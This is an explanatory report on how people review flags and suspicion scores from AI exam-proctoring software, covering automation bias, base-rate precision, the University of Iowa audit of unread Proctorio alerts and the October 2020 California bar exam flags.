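# Human review of AI proctoring flags and instructor reliance on suspicion scores

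## How proctoring flags are reviewed, and by whom

Online proctoring is the supervision of exams taken outside a test centre, usually at home, through the camera, microphone and screen of the test-taker's own computer. *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020), a philosophical study from the University of Melbourne, dates the first commercial platforms to 2008. It cites a 2020 poll in which 54% of educational institutions used such software.

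Some proctoring services have a person watch the exam through the camera, but many do not. In automated proctoring, software records the session and flags any moment that matches a rule or model for suspicious behaviour. Usually it then adds up the flags into a score for the whole session. A person still has to look at the recording and decide whether the student cheated, and vendors cite this human review when critics question the software's accuracy. Who reviews the recordings, and how often they do so, varies a great deal between exams.

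### From recording to finding

Suppose a student takes a midterm in her bedroom. Before the exam, the software checks that her webcam works, has her hold an identity card up to it, and may ask her to show the whole room. It then records what the instructor has selected, such as her face, the sound in the room, her screen, and the web pages she opens. During the exam, she looks down and to the left for a few seconds. She may be reading notes or doing a sum in her head. The software cannot distinguish between the two, and it flags the moment. As soon as she submits, a report appears in the instructor's online gradebook.

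Everything after that depends on people. The instructor may never open the report, or may go straight to the flag, watch ten seconds of video and decide that it is nothing, in which case the student will probably never hear of it. If the video seems to show misconduct, the instructor accuses the student, either by writing to her or by filing a complaint with the office that handles academic misconduct. Then somebody, perhaps the same instructor or a hearing panel, decides whether she broke a rule and sets any penalty. The reviewer (whoever examines the recording) and the decision-maker (whoever makes the finding) can be the same person. They can also work for different organisations, and the decision-maker may then rely on the reviewer's note and a timestamp.

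Most of the triggers are crude. Proctorio (2021), an Arizona vendor with over 500 client institutions, listed three webcam triggers in a letter to six US senators: head movement that may mean the student is reading something away from the device, no face in the picture, and two faces in the picture. It also annotates the sound recording. Respondus Monitor, made by Respondus, flags a student who is missing from the frame or seems to have been replaced by someone else. It also flags equipment and lighting problems, including a dropped internet connection, an unplugged webcam, and repeated warnings about bad lighting, as well as a student's decision to switch those warnings off.

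### Who looks, who decides and who pays

Five arrangements cover most exams. The lines between them blur in practice, since a customer can buy more than one.

| Arrangement | Who sees the footage | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor review | The course's teaching staff | The instructor, or a conduct panel after a referral | The university for the licence, the instructor in hours |
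| Central university office | Staff of a testing or integrity office, then the instructor if they pass it on | The instructor or a conduct panel | The university, for the licence and the salaries |
| Vendor review | The vendor's staff first, then the customer | The customer | The customer, as an extra |
| Live proctoring | A proctor during the exam, the customer afterwards | The customer, though the proctor can step in | The customer, or the test taker through a fee |
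| Licensing body | The body's own staff, sometimes after the vendor's | The body, under its own rules | The body, mostly out of exam fees |

Instructors usually review the flags when a university buys only automated proctoring. Proctorio told the senators that automated proctoring was its most popular service and that the reviewer was "typically faculty for a course". At one University of Pittsburgh school, the *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* limits the recordings to course faculty. In a guide for exam administrators, Proctorio (2021) promised that only authorised officials of the institution could decrypt the images, and that the company itself never could. This protects privacy, but it also means that nobody reviews the recordings if the instructor does not. In the industry, "AI-only proctoring" means that the vendor sells the recording and the flags and leaves any review to the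 customer. ProctorU, a rival company, stopped selling this product in 2021.

A university can instead send the recordings from many courses to one office. The staff there see enough sessions to know what an ordinary one looks like, and they have no history with the student. But they do not know the exam, so they have to ask the instructor to learn, for example, that twenty students looked down at the same moment because question 14 needs scratch paper.

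In vendor review, the proctoring company's own staff check the software's results before the customer does. In Proctorio's version, "Professional Review", proctors watch the recordings after the exam and send a report that narrows down what the customer should watch. The customer still receives every session, including those the proctors passed over, and still has to make the decision. Examity's *Flag System* describes a similar service, in which an audit team reviews each exam a second time and can edit or add flags, though not for customers on the Automated Standard product. Proctorio said in 2021 that only a small percentage of its customers paid for its review service, and that the same was true of its live proctoring.

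A live proctor watches while the exam runs. Proctorio's were full-time employees with a background check and five weeks of training, and they followed the customer's instructions for handling problems. In a cheaper hybrid, "Live Pop-In", the software alerts a proctor, who then enters the session. Coghlan and colleagues point out a difference between live proctoring and later review that has little to do with accuracy. In an exam hall, the main tool against cheating is a warning at the moment of the offence. A live proctor can settle the matter by telling a student to put the phone away, whereas a reviewer who finds the phone on a recording three days later can only let it go or start a case.

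Licensing bodies, such as the state bars that admit lawyers in the United States, buy the same kinds of software but have no course instructors, so their own staff review the flags. They also hold their own hearings, and a candidate could be kept out of the profession. Testing companies that serve this market sometimes build the review into the workflow. YouTestMe's *How to Grade a Proctoring Report of Proctorio* describes a platform that lists attempts with incomplete reports, and a designated proctor opens each recording and adds a comment. In Proctorio's own guide, the exam administrator clicks on the attempts that need review.

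Under any of these arrangements, the vendor does not decide whether a student cheated. Examity supplies a timestamped summary of events, after which it is "solely the responsibility" of the instructor or administrator to decide whether anyone cheated. Respondus begins its tips for instructors with "Flags aren't cheating." Proctorio went furthest, telling the senators that its software could not make inaccurate determinations about exam integrity because it made no determinations.

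Vendors correctly describe who signs the accusation, but that person has not necessarily checked the evidence. *Check the box!*, an experiment on software that ranks job applicants, measured how long participants spent on the pages behind the ranking and how much they clicked. Those who checked less picked fewer of the right applicants. Making participants responsible for the decision did not lead them to check more or choose better. Judging a student is a different task, and an instructor may take an accusation more seriously than a participant takes a pretend hire. Still, the vendors' division of labour assumes that the responsible person will do the checking, and that assumption failed in this experiment.

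### What the reviewer sees

Instructors who open the Proctorio Gradebook see a list of the class before they see any video. The list is ranked by suspicion level, from the highest percentages in red to the lowest in green. Instructions from Cal State Fullerton list the columns as name, time of submission, attempt number, exam score, annotations, abnormalities and suspicion level. The University of Michigan's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview* also lists a profile picture and a small red, yellow and green timeline for each attempt. One more click opens the recording, a log that defines each incident, and a slider for moving along the timeline to the yellow and red frames.

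Before seeing any evidence, the reviewer therefore knows who the student is, how well she did, and how suspicious the software rates her. If a weak student has a high mark and a high suspicion score, the reviewer may already suspect her of cheating.

The percentage is less reliable than it looks. Fullerton describes it as a quick calculation from the number of frames the software marked as suspicious and any abnormal behaviour it detected. Customers decide how much each kind of behaviour counts. Proctorio gave the senators the example of an exam in which heavy website use counts a lot and looking away from the screen counts little. Proctorio's *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide* adds that the level is zero by default, so the software flags no one until an administrator changes the settings.

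The customer can also change these settings after the exam. Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020) tells instructors that moving from Lenient to Moderate will raise students' suspicion levels and moving back will lower them. MeasureUp's *How to understand the proctoring report*, written for users of a test-preparation company, explains that the system recalculates after each change of severity, and that the "abnormalities" compare one test taker with everyone else in the exam. A student can therefore stand out because of what her classmates did. Someone who sees only the number on a misconduct form would be unlikely to realize this, or that two instructors can get different numbers from the same recording, or that a suspicion level of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the student cheated.

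Respondus Monitor gives a coarser result, which is perhaps less misleading. It rates each session's Review Priority as Low, Medium or High, with a bar running from green to red. Respondus bases the rating on the webcam video, data from the computer and network, and the student's interaction with the exam, but doesn't tell instructors exactly how it weights them. Instructors choose the sensitivity. Standard is the default, Strict also flags a face that is partly out of view, and Relaxed requires little more than a person somewhere in the frame. Respondus recommends Relaxed for exams where students may use notes or write on paper. An instructor who leaves such an exam on Standard should expect many flags for students looking down.

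Respondus calls a flag a false positive when the software gets the event wrong, such as when it marks a student as missing although her face is plainly in the picture. By that definition, a flag on a student who leaned out of view to pick up a pen is a true positive. Under a wider definition, which is more useful to students, a false positive is any flag on a session in which nobody broke a rule. Accuracy figures can differ greatly depending on the definition.

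Examity's flags involve more human judgment. Green means no incident. Yellow means that somebody broke a rule without necessarily cheating, and the company's example is a small child wandering into the room. Red means clearly aberrant behaviour, and a blue alert marks a technical problem or a question. Each flag has a timestamp and a note. Test takers cannot see any of this during or after the exam. Examity normally destroys exam data after 60 days but keeps it for a year after a red flag, so it destroys the recordings of unflagged students sooner, though a reviewer might want them for comparison.

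### Why a warning sways the person who checks it

Long before exams were proctored by webcam, psychologists studying pilots and plant operators had named the mistakes that reviewers of flags can make. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) separates misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself, is a form of misuse. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because no automated alert appeared, and commission errors, where people follow the machine's instructions without verifying them, or even despite contrary evidence in front of them.

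One experiment in that report, which Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, measured both. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button in response to 100 events over the session. One group had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges never did.

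On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and almost a quarter followed it all six times. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Over all 100 events, the group with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

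Unlike Skitka's students, an exam reviewer doesn't have to operate a joystick and can watch the clip twice. But the students could check a gauge that gave a definite answer, while a video of someone glancing left is weak evidence of cheating. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The bias also occurs with newer tools. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a recent review, cites a randomised study in which physicians working with a modern language model showed the bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

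A flag can cause confirmation bias as well as automation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already suspects. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, doctors with confirmation bias give too much weight to whatever fits the presumed diagnosis, while those with automation bias accept the system's guidance and stop looking. The remedy depends on the bias. Requiring instructors to watch the video would help if they report students straight from the ranked list, but not if they already watch it and read a student's expression as guilty because the frame is red. Experiments at the Duolingo English Test in 2025 looked for confirmation bias in trained reviewers of exam recordings.

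Coghlan and colleagues add an argument specific to AI proctoring. Some flags are easy to check, such as a different person in the chair, but others concern faint voices or slight changes in the light. Vendors promote the software partly by claiming that it detects what a human would miss. A reviewer who plays a flagged clip and hears no whisper could therefore conclude either that the flag was false or that the software detected a sound she couldn't hear. The second conclusion is rational if she believes the vendors' claim, but her review then no longer serves as a check on the software.

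Disuse, or relying on automation too little, is the opposite problem. Parasuraman and Riley attribute it mainly to false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the target event is. People learn that the alarm is usually wrong and stop responding, even when it is right. An instructor who has opened fifteen sessions marked red and found only students thinking has good reason to skip the sixteenth.

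### Why rare cheating is hard to find

*AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) describes how tedious it is to review whole recordings. Reviewers who watch everything instead of relying on flags may also miss cheating, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage search in which the rate of missed targets rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

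*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People wanted more evidence before reporting a target, by 1.8 standard deviations, though the true figure may be lower because the smaller studies found bigger shifts. Their ability to tell a target from a distractor hardly changed (a standardised difference of 0.13, which was not significant). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists two further mechanisms: searchers give up sooner, and their eyes are less drawn to the target's features.

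Becker and colleagues also tested a remedy. They mixed 50 trials with a known target into 250 real ones and told people after each known trial where the target had been. People then caught more of the real targets. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, and a proctoring office could add staged cheating to its reviewers' queue. However, people improved mostly at finding targets that resembled the planted ones, so a reviewer trained on staged phones might still miss an earpiece.

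Feedback may be the most important complication for exam review. The shift towards "nothing there" is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues recount that in some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count milder cases as real ones get rarer. Exam reviewers seldom learn whether a student cheated. After two hundred innocent recordings, a reviewer might become quicker to clear the next one, or might start to find a look at the ceiling suspicious. The pooled studies used letters, shapes, luggage and medical images, so they cannot show which would happen.

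### What a flag is worth

All of this gets worse or better with one quantity, the share of flagged sessions in which a student really did break a rule. Statisticians call it precision. It depends on how common cheating is as much as on how good the software is. If *p* is the share of sessions with cheating, *d* the share of those that the software flags, and *f* the share of honest sessions that it flags, then

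precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In a hypothetical example, a university runs 1,000 sessions, and students cheat in 50 of them. The software flags 60% of the sessions with cheating, which is 30, and 20% of the 950 honest ones, which is 190. The reviewer gets 220 flagged sessions, 30 of which involve cheating, so the precision is about 14%.

The software helps somewhat, since a reviewer would find cheating in 14% of flagged sessions, compared with 5% of all sessions and under 3% of the 780 unflagged ones. But six flags in seven are false. With the same software, precision would drop to about 3% if only 10 students had cheated and rise to 43% if 200 had. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about cars, where even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly go off for nothing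 if collisions are rare.

The outcome for the students then depends on the reviewer. The two middle rows below use additional invented rates for a reviewer who watches every flagged session.

| What the reviewer does | Cheaters accused | Honest students accused | Cheaters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 30 | 190 | 20 |
| Upholds 80% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 24 | 19 | 26 |
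| Upholds 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones | 24 | 38 | 26 |
| Opens no recording and acts on no flag | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Accepting every flag is very harmful to honest students, and a reviewer who reports people straight from the score, without opening anything, produces the same row. In the middle rows, a reviewer who correctly dismisses nine false flags in ten still accuses almost as many honest students as cheaters, because there are so many false flags. If the red frame sways her slightly, so that she upholds one false flag in five, most of the people she accuses are innocent. Reviewing 220 sessions at ten minutes each also takes her about 37 hours.

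The 60% in the example may overstate how well the software works. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which six students cheated on request. The proctoring software flagged none of them, and people who reviewed the video caught one. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how an instructor who watches only the flagged sessions will miss any cheating in the sessions the software doesn't flag.

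The reviewer in the last row neither accuses nor catches anyone. The university has still paid for the licence and holds 1,000 recordings of people in their homes. In return it gets deterrence, which Respondus calls the foremost purpose of its product. This kind of deterrence depends on students believing that somebody might watch.

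## Instructors who left flags unread: the University of Iowa audit, 2020

In the fall of 2019, the University of Iowa's Distance and Online Education department offered to review Proctorio flags for instructors who used the software for online exams. Most instructors declined, and most of the flags in their courses then went unread.

Internal auditors discovered this while checking online education for the Iowa Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities. The board's *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) summarizes their work in a paragraph. Iowa offered more than 600 online courses each semester, and the auditors wanted better disaster-recovery plans, checks on course quality, and procedures "to consistently review Proctorio alerts" (flags). Vanessa Miller (2020) reported in a newspaper article, *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, that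 73% of instructors had declined the department's help. In their courses, 14% of the alerts were reviewed, compared with over 90% in the courses of the other 27%, where the department reviewed them.

Instructors chose which group they were in, so the 14% figure comes from people who had turned down help, and the average instructor might have done better. The 90% figure depends less on that choice because the department's staff did the reviewing. Neither account defines a review, so watching ten seconds of video may count as much as watching the whole recording. Neither account explains which alerts the instructors opened, either. If they began at the top of Proctorio's ranked list, they may have caught much more than 14% of the cheating the software flagged.

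The auditors wrote that unread alerts were "increasing the risk that academic misconduct may go undetected", and they wanted a process that "holds instructors accountable". Neither account mentions false accusations. An unread flag harms an honest student only if the instructor acts on the suspicion score alone, and the percentages cannot show whether any instructor did.

The university responded by making the department's review the default for instructors using Proctorio. This gets the alerts reviewed without holding instructors accountable. It also creates a risk that the auditors did not raise. A department that reviews 90% of the alerts will miss fewer cheats than an instructor who reviews 14%, but it has many more chances to uphold a false flag against an honest student. The share of alerts reviewed does not measure how often Iowa's reviewers judged correctly.

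Management expected to finish its action plans by August 2021. In a later status list, the University of Iowa (2022) moved the follow-up from September 2021 to September 2022, and the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022) then listed it as closed. Presumably the auditors were satisfied, but the board's docket gives no new review rate.

### How 14% of alerts became 14% of faculty

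Across all of Iowa's Proctorio courses, the review rate must have been higher than 14%, because the department was reviewing nearly everything it received. Suppose that alerts were spread evenly, so that the 73% of instructors who declined help had 73% of the alerts. Then the overall rate was

0.73 × 14% + 0.27 × 90% ≈ 35%,

or about a third. The assumption could be well off. If the instructors who declined had small classes and only half of the alerts, the overall rate would be 52%. If they had nine alerts in ten, it would be about 22%.

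The figure became widely known in an altered form that ProctorU (2021) gave it. In May 2021, the company announced that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring, partly because customers were reviewing only about 11% of its flagged sessions. In support, it said the Iowa audit had found that faculty reviewed just 14% of flagged test sessions. ProctorU had replaced alerts with sessions, although one session can produce many alerts, and had left out the courses where the department did the reviewing. The 14% figure is too low as a rate of review by anybody and probably a little high as a rate of review by faculty, who reviewed about 10% of all alerts on the even-spread assumption. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software driven online proctoring* (2021) repeated ProctorU's version.

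Inside Higher Ed then misreported the share of alerts as a share of people, writing that only 14% of faculty members were analysing their Proctorio results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, repeated this and concluded from it that instructors were punishing students on automated results without watching the videos. The EFF said this was "clearly what has been happening, perhaps the majority of the time".

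The audit doesn't support either step. The 14% figure could mean that every instructor opened one alert in seven, perhaps sensibly starting with the worst, or that one instructor in seven opened every alert and the rest opened none, which would have left most courses without any review. These patterns call for different remedies. EFF's conclusion also requires a count of students whom instructors penalised over flags that nobody had watched, and the Iowa percentages don't cover penalties. An instructor who ignores the recordings may well ignore the scores too. It would help if each vendor published how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss, as EFF requested.

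### Why instructors don't look

The obvious explanation for the unread flags is lack of time. ProctorU estimated that reviewing one exam for a class of 150 takes nine hours. Classes of that size are normal where this software is popular. *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021), a study for the University of Colorado Boulder's faculty assembly, found that courses using Proctorio averaged 99 students in business and 135 in arts and sciences. Proctorio counted 329,013 proctored assessments there in the pandemic year, an average of more than 400 per instructor even if no instructor used the software in more than one term.

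But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation at Iowa, where the department offered to review the alerts and 73% of instructors declined. Some may have meant to review the alerts themselves and never did. Others may have disliked the idea of strangers judging their students. Accepting the offer also has a drawback, because an instructor who hears from the department that a student seems to have cheated has to do something about it. Changing the default would help most with instructors who had given the matter little thought, and least with those who didn't want to know about possible cheating.

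Instructors may also have learned to distrust the flags and so neglected them, the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. Some colleges come close to teaching this distrust. Tufts University's *How do I review an incident report?* tells instructors that most flagged actions are false positives, such as when a student hands in the exam and then closes ProctorU before logging out of the course website. But the same page says it is very important to review both the report and the video. Algonquin College's *Proctoring Reports* says that even incidents marked red are very likely innocent, particularly when the software has detected speech.

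Even a flag that looks right may not lead to a finding of cheating. The instructors whom Casagrand and colleagues interviewed agreed with members of Boulder's Honor Code Advisory Board that Proctorio's data were not enough to find a student responsible. Instructors used the data to start a conversation, and students confronted with the recording either gave a plausible explanation or confessed. If a student denied cheating, the board members who saw such cases said they would be uncomfortable relying on the data alone. So the instructor spends hours on recordings and has an awkward meeting for a case that may fail unless the student confesses.

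*Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (Balash, Korkes and colleagues, 2023), from George Washington University, is the best survey of instructors' reasons. It was sent to 3,460 people who had taught in 2020–21, but only 125 completed it, and just 26 had used proctoring software. One of the 26 gave up on the camera halfway through the course. Students had become so anxious that they emailed to explain any movement they made, and the instructor had realised how hard it would be to prove cheating. Another complained of not having enough staff to watch. A third turned off the automatic warnings to students but watched the recordings afterwards for "egregious violations".

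Balash and colleagues did not ask how many flags anyone reviewed, so their survey can suggest reasons flags go unread but cannot give a rate to compare with Iowa's. Fourteen of the 26 said their software had reported no potential cheating. Some of them may have had honest classes or used only a locked-down browser, since just 13 had turned on webcam recording. Others may never have opened the report.

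### Cameras as a deterrent

An instructor can leave every flag unread and still think the software works, if its purpose is to deter students from cheating. Casagrand and colleagues concluded that deterrence was the greater effect of Proctorio at Boulder. Instructors there told them that determined cheats would always find a way, but that the chance of being caught kept wavering students honest. Casagrand and colleagues acknowledge that most of these instructors were enthusiasts. Their report is based on informal talks with ten instructors and three members of the honour code board, and they had no way to measure how much cheating the cameras prevented.

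Opinion at George Washington was less favourable. Eleven of the 26 users agreed that proctoring made their students less likely to cheat, and eleven disagreed. Sixteen thought it caught cheating at most half the time. A medical school instructor described a deterrent effect even when the monitoring is not switched on, because students who go through the system "are under the impression that they are always being monitored". On this view, a review adds little because there may be no recording.

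The University of Texas at Austin's experience could be read the same way. A university report quoted in the AI Incident Database says that instructors used proctoring tools extensively in 2020–21 but referred only 27 cases to the conduct office, which upheld 13. The report concluded that the benefit was too small to justify the anxiety and expense. But the number of referrals can't show whether the cameras deterred cheating, nobody reviewed the flags, or instructors settled matters privately, because a low count would be expected in each case.

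Deterrence without review can fail because students talk to each other. *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, an opinion piece from ProctorU in Times Higher Education, argues that students quickly work out that their teacher is unlikely to have time to watch. ProctorU was selling an alternative to AI-only proctoring when it made this argument, but the argument is plausible. A student who has looked at her notes during three exams and heard nothing has reason to expect the same in the fourth. Universities can word their warnings so that they are true whether or not anyone reviews the recordings. At Texas A&M University-Commerce, students had to acknowledge a notice before the exam saying that the instructor "can review a recording" if the algorithm observes too much suspicious behaviour.

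CU Boulder paid about $114,500 for a year of campus-wide Proctorio. According to the university's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*, campus leaders decided not to renew the licence when it ran out in August 2024. Only 6% of instructors were using the software, and 80% of the faculty who answered a survey said online proctoring was not necessary for their courses.

### Handing the recordings to an office

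Iowa kept its central review and later switched its software to Honorlock, a competitor of Proctorio. In 2024, the university's *Exams and Proctoring* page listed a review of recorded sessions among the services for online sections. Its current *Proctored Exam Support* page lists "integrity review" for online and hybrid courses, but not for in-person courses, which get only basic support.

The instructor still makes the decision. Under the University of Iowa's *New Guidelines for using honorlock beginning summer 2026*, a student should explain any incident to the instructor in writing. The instructor can accept an innocent explanation and let the student correct the behaviour, or impose a penalty. When the office forwards a session, though, the instructor may start watching the video knowing that both the software and a colleague found something in it.

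Most reviews should find nothing, and the University of Iowa prepared for that outcome. Its *Sample Message*, written for the Proctorio years, is a letter for instructors to send after watching a recording with a high suspicion level. In the example, noise in the room caused the score. The letter says that the instructor does not believe the student committed misconduct, then reminds her to find a quiet room, clear her desk and keep her eyes on the monitor. An innocent student may not enjoy receiving it, but it shows her that someone watched the recording, which supports deterrence better than a notice that recordings could be reviewed.

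Florida State University went in the opposite direction in the summer of 2021, when its testing centre stopped evaluating Honorlock recordings for signs of cheating. The university's *Academic Integrity* (2021), a guide for instructors, says that those who still use the software must review the recordings themselves. It recommends a non-adversarial meeting over Zoom, where the instructor can show the student the recording without handing over the exam questions. If the instructor still thinks it more likely than not that the student cheated, the student gets at least five class days to choose how to resolve the case.

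Under the guide, before any of this, the instructor asks the faculty office whether the student has any prior violations. There may be a good procedural reason, since a second offence can call for a different process. But learning of an old offence before hearing the student's explanation invites confirmation bias, and the instructor no longer has a testing centre to give a second opinion. More likely, the instructor never gets that far. If Florida State's instructors behaved like those at Iowa who turned down help, they left about six alerts in seven unread. They may have read somewhat more, because some of them would gladly have left the job to the testing centre.

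## A licensing body reviews 3,190 flagged applicants: the California bar exam, October 2020

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, held its bar exam online for the first time in October 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam software, made by ExamSoft, flagged more than a third of the applicants. Unlike most of Iowa's instructors, the State Bar had staff whose job was to follow up, and by early January they had dismissed nearly all the flags. In the meantime, the State Bar had told 432 applicants that it suspected them of breaking the rules and had asked them to respond within ten days without seeing the video.

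### From 8,920 applicants to 47

At a December meeting of the Committee of Bar Examiners, a State Bar manager said that 8,920 applicants had taken the exam online and that 3,190 of them had flagged videos, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. Other reports give about 9,300 test takers. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) explains the difference, reporting that 9,301 people took the whole exam, about 96% of them online. The State Bar sent 432 violation notices and had affirmed 47 of them by January 8, 2021, with six still pending, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

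| Stage | Applicants | Share of the previous stage | Share of all online applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the remote exam | 8,920 | | 100% |
| Flagged | 3,190 | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Notice affirmed by January 8 | 47 | 10.9% | 0.5% |

The flag rate looks less extreme given the exam's length. The State Bar of California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020) lists five one-hour essays, two 90-minute blocks of multiple-choice questions and a 90-minute practical task, so most applicants sat eight recorded sessions. If each session had an independent 5.4% chance of a flag, about 36% of applicants would get at least one. Flags cluster, because a problem such as a faulty microphone can affect several of a person's sessions, so the real rate per session was probably higher than 5.4%. Still, two days of recording will produce many more flagged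 people than a one-hour quiz with the same software and settings.

The State Bar's spokeswoman described the 47 affirmed cases as about 1.5% of those flagged, in Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). This figure is the share of flagged applicants whom the State Bar was prepared to sanction, not the precision of the flags. Staff dropped a notice if the evidence was insufficient, so an applicant who read from notes taped beside her screen would count as cleared if the camera never showed the notes. The true share of rule-breakers among flagged applicants could therefore be well above 1.5%. The share whom the State Bar caught cheating in the ordinary sense was below 1.5%, because the affirmed cases included people who had food or drink in the room. The figure also doesn't cover the 5,730 applicants without a flag, some of whom may have cheated.

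The figure is more useful as an upper limit on wrongful findings. Even if every flag was false, the State Bar upheld only 47 of them, or 1.5%, compared with the 10% assumed for the more careful reviewer in the hypothetical university example. Its staff clearly did not just defer to the software. They did worse at choosing whom to notify. By January 8, the State Bar had withdrawn notices accusing 379 applicants, about 12% of those flagged.

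### Reviewing without seeing the flag

Before the exam, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the software because of its facial recognition, and a group of law school deans also objected to the software. Cantil-Sakauye (2020), then California's chief justice, replied to the deans that people would make the decisions. She attached a letter in which the State Bar promised at least four "independent layers of human review" before any final finding. Proctors working for ExamSoft's partner companies would conduct two of these reviews, and State Bar reviewers at least two more.

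After an applicant uploaded the recording, software searched the sound and video for anomalies, such as an empty chair or a drink on the desk. A vendor proctor then reviewed the recording, and State Bar staff reviewed what the vendor had sent and decided who should receive a notice. Finally, managers in the admissions office watched the videos of applicants who had received notices and affirmed or denied each notice.

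In Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), ExamSoft's chief executive, Sebastian Vos, said that the vendor's proctors worked "blindly" and "have no idea what the AI said". He said this helped remove bias against people of color, disabled people and people in religious dress, whom the software might flag unfairly. Blind review should also prevent automation bias and confirmation bias, at least as far as the flag causes them. A proctor who doesn't know which moments the software flagged can't defer to the flags, and has no particular reason to see guilt in the applicant's face at those moments. But the proctor can still see the applicant's face, so any prejudice the proctor already has can still affect the review.

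A second opinion is also more useful if it is independent. Suppose the software and the proctor each wrongly mark 10% of honest sessions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 1% of honest sessions would then get both marks, but 19% would get at least one. Blind review therefore makes false flags rarer only if the customer requires the two to agree, and makes them more common if the vendor passes on every session that either of them marked.

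ExamSoft seems to have used something between the two. According to EFF in 2021, the company told six US senators that its proctors "also flag anomalies" and that a second person reviews discrepancies in the findings. The 3,190 flagged applicants may therefore include some whom only a proctor flagged, although most press reports attribute all the flags to the software. This is another reason not to use 1.5% as the software's precision.

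It is doubtful that the review was blind. The State Bar of California told applicants before the exam that two rounds of human proctors would screen "any events flagged by the AI". A proctor who receives an event because the software flagged it knows what the software found. Blind review also requires watching the whole recording, since directing a proctor to a particular minute would reveal the flag. At 9.5 hours per applicant, that would be up to 85,000 hours of video, or more than 40 years of full-time work at normal speed. Vos may have been describing ExamSoft's usual service, or the procedure may have changed after July. In either case, the State Bar's own review was not blind. Its staff knew that they were looking at flagged applicants, and its managers knew that a colleague had already found enough for a notice.

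EFF asked why nearly all the flags turned out to be false if ExamSoft's reviewers had examined them carefully. This is partly because the vendor's proctors and the State Bar had different tasks. Vos, in *Responding to Senators*, wrote that the proctors had classroom training and supervised practice, but that only the client's own staff could decide whether a violation had occurred. A proctor who reported a coffee cup or eyes that were out of view had done her job, even if the State Bar later dismissed the flag. But nearly all the publicly recorded dismissals happened at the State Bar, so the vendor's two layers of review protected applicants much less than the promise of four layers suggested.

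### The standard of proof

The managers could affirm a notice only on "clear and convincing evidence". In American law, this standard requires a claim to be highly probable, which is stricter than the "more likely than not" standard Florida State asks its instructors to use but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The State Bar of California's *Guidelines Governing the Interpretation and Application of Chapter 6*, the rules on exam conduct, require the State Bar to meet this standard at a hearing for both the violation and the sanction. In the winter of 2020, the managers also applied it at an earlier stage, when deciding whether to affirm a notice.

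This standard of proof strongly protects applicants accused of cheating, because a few seconds of someone looking left can hardly make it highly probable that she was reading notes. It protects applicants much less when the rule forbids what the camera records. Leaving the view of the webcam outside a scheduled break was itself a violation, so a clear video of an empty chair would be enough, and the State Bar did not have to prove why the applicant had left or whether she gained anything by it.

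The State Bar also classed leaving the webcam's view as "indisputable", so applicants could not contest it at a hearing. The same applied to having a phone or study notes in the room, but an applicant accused of having coffee could ask for a hearing. Under the June 2025 version of the guidelines, leaving the webcam's view still brings a zero for the session and a referral to the unit that assesses applicants' moral character, with no hearing. A phone on a desk is fairly easy to recognise, but software can fail to detect the face of an applicant who is still in the chair, and a hearing might correct that mistake.

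### Ten days to answer, without the video

The notices went out in December. The State Bar stressed that a notice was not a finding, and that applicants could respond in writing before it made one. But the possible consequences ranged from a warning to a zero for the entire exam and a mark against the applicant's character, and many recipients had no idea anything had gone wrong. EFF quoted some of the one-line charges. One was "No audible sound was detected". Another was that the applicant's eyes had been out of the camera's view for a prolonged period, with no indication of when.

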